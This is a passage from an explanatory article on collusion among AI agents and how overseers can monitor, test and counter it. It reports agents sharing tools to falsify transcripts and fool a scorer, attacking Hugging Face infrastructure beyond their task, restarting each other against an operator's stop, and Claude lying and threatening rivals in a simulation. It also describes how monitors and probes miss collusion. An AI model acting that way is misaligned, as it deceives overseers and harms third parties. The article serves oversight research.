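Rose and colleagues describe how a monitor can combine such evidence during a run while limiting false alarms. The monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios, here 3 for each step, and raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. If the group is innocent, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most $\alpha$. For a 1% limit, the product must reach 100, which takes five steps in this example. The strict guarantee no longer holds when the monitor must also search for the colluding subgroup, and Rose and colleagues know of no single test that works best for every group size.

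A group of safe agents can also be unsafe even when no step is suspicious. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group may not accept correction even if every agent in it does. Suppose two agents obey every order to stop, but each also restarts the other after a crash. If an operator stops one, the other may restart it, although neither has refused an order.

Agents can also influence one another's standards. One of the July agents recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

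### How help weakens oversight without targeting it

When developers evaluate agents separately, they assume that each agent works without help from the others. Suppose a copy working alone solves a task 10% of the time, and 20 copies attempt it. If the first to succeed posts the answer in time for the others to use it, the chance that all 20 pass is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The developer would greatly overestimate what one copy can do and might choose the wrong safeguards, even if the agent that posted the answer only meant to help.

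Review by other agents has a similar weakness. If each of two unrelated reviewers misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time. Two copies that always overlook the same things both miss it 10% of the time, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Hammond and colleagues warn that many proposals for supervising advanced AI use one system to check or challenge another, and so depend on the systems not cooperating. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

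When agents help each other, they can also damage records they were not thinking about. In July, agents shared tools for falsifying parts of their own transcripts to try to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts. The entries they noticed were small tests, but people later had to rely on the same transcripts to work out what had happened.

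### Testing what drives the behaviour

An overseer can learn more about an agent's motives by changing one part of a situation at a time. For example, an agent with its own task and score might find a note in a shared folder from another agent, asking it to run a calculation that would use 5% of its budget. The overseer runs this situation 100 times and finds, say, that the agent helps in 60 runs. The overseer then changes the situation in one of four ways.

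They can replace the copy that wrote the note with a different model, and tell the agent so. If the agent now helps in only 20 runs, its belief about who is asking matters. If it still helps in about 60, it is probably not favouring copies. The wording of the note should stay the same, since a different model might write a less persuasive one.

Removing the shared folder tests how persistently the agent tries to communicate. An agent that returns to its own task was communicating because the folder was available, but one that searches for another place to write has a stronger tendency to seek contact. The experimenters should run this version on a sealed system, where no channel the agent finds can carry messages out.

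Researchers can also vary who benefits when an agent is asked to do a calculation. The result could help another agent, help the user, raise the agent's own score, or help nobody because the other agent has already finished. An agent that does the calculation equally often in all four versions, including the one where it knows the work is useless, is probably following the request rather than weighing the benefits. If it does the calculation only when its own score rises, it is acting in its own interest.

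The most direct test of danger is to plant a note asking the agent for something it should refuse, such as a file marked off limits that the experimenters have filled with worthless data. They can record whether the agent complies, whether it stops when an overseer tells it to, and whether it uses a reporting button they have provided. This would supply answers that most rows of the table lack.

Small differences in such tests are weak evidence. If the true rate of helping is 60% in two versions, chance alone will often make the results differ by 10 percentage points over 100 runs of each, and occasionally by more than 14. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the situation as a test, so tests that resemble the developer's ordinary tasks would be the most informative.

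### Countermeasures and their results

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, after finding that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. Its August reports give no results for this training.

The company is also expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the impossible tasks that led many agents to the message board in July. OpenAI has published no results for this measure either, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a pass and 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is broken, and expects to solve a working version half the time. If it estimates an 80% chance that the task is broken, reporting earns 0.4 points on average and continuing earns 0.1, so it should stop. If it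 estimates only a 10% chance, reporting earns 0.05 and continuing earns 0.45, so the reward does not encourage it to give up early.

This reward requires the grader to know which tasks are broken, but a task that no model has solved may just be very hard. An agent could also earn the full point by cheating successfully, which is more than it gets for an honest report. Safe stopping is therefore most attractive to an agent when the grader also checks how it got its answer.

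The results for monitoring are more encouraging. OpenAI used records of the incident to test a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and actions. It concluded that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already understood the incident and had used hindsight to help its monitors recognise such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch something unfamiliar. An alert must also lead to action, and the one in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

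Another safeguard, auto-review, uses a second model to check actions that need special permission before an agent takes them. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

The largest reported effect came from changing the agents' instructions and software. OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower than with the simpler prompts it uses in research. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and has not published the original rate. It also changed the prompt and the software together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

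Even if the rate of incidents falls a hundredfold, a large test may still have many of them. If 20% of agents would otherwise compromise infrastructure, the rate falls to 0.2%, which is still 40 out of 20,000 agents. One of them could share its method with the other agents. The test also measured only infrastructure compromise, so it doesn't show that the production prompt made agents less willing to help one another.

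Monitoring agents' messages and reasoning will not catch all collusion. Rose and colleagues tested detectors on several kinds of collusion, including cases where agents had learned to collude without being told to. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion. The researchers therefore also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

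Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then tested them on a card game with a different form of instructed collusion. For each of four models, the best method ranked a colluding run above an honest one at least 99% of the time. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that agents had learned without instructions. This is a serious limitation for detecting unintended cooperation among copies, since nobody instructed the July agents to work together.

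*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests giving this kind of work to separate overseer agents that have no stake in the reward of the agents they watch. The overseers could look for suspicious patterns in both results and messages, and respond by slowing agents down or calling in a person. Anderson warns against relying on another AI grader to penalise bad behaviour in training. If the behaviour still leads to high scores, the model may learn a less visible form of it.

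### What training cooperation away would cost

Training agents to ignore one another would be the simplest way to prevent collusion, but it would leave them more exposed to miscoordination and conflict, the other two failures that Hammond and colleagues describe. They might delete each other's work, repeat the same failed experiment or fight over a shared codebase, as some of Anthropic's agents did.

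According to Anderson, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a contest in which agents run simulated businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with separate training on business tasks. When it left both out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic removed both at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does suggest that teaching a model to distrust other agents can make it behave worse.

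Anderson also points out that an agent trained to stick to its goal may become harder for people to correct, because the habit that stops it from following a persuasive peer could also make it slower to accept a new instruction from its user. Training should therefore teach it to check who has authority over the task, rather than to resist every attempt to change its mind.

Some of the behaviour worth keeping appeared during the July incident, such as the warnings about destructive experiments and the veto on the email. An agent that ignored all messages from peers would not have joined the attack on Hugging Face at a peer's request, but it would also have ignored the veto.

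A developer that measures only how often its model refuses unauthorised requests can't tell whether the model recognises them or refuses everything. The test should therefore also include legitimate messages, such as a subagent asking the lead agent for a missing file or a copy warning that a shared tool is broken. A model that refuses the unauthorised requests and still responds to the legitimate messages has learned to tell them apart.
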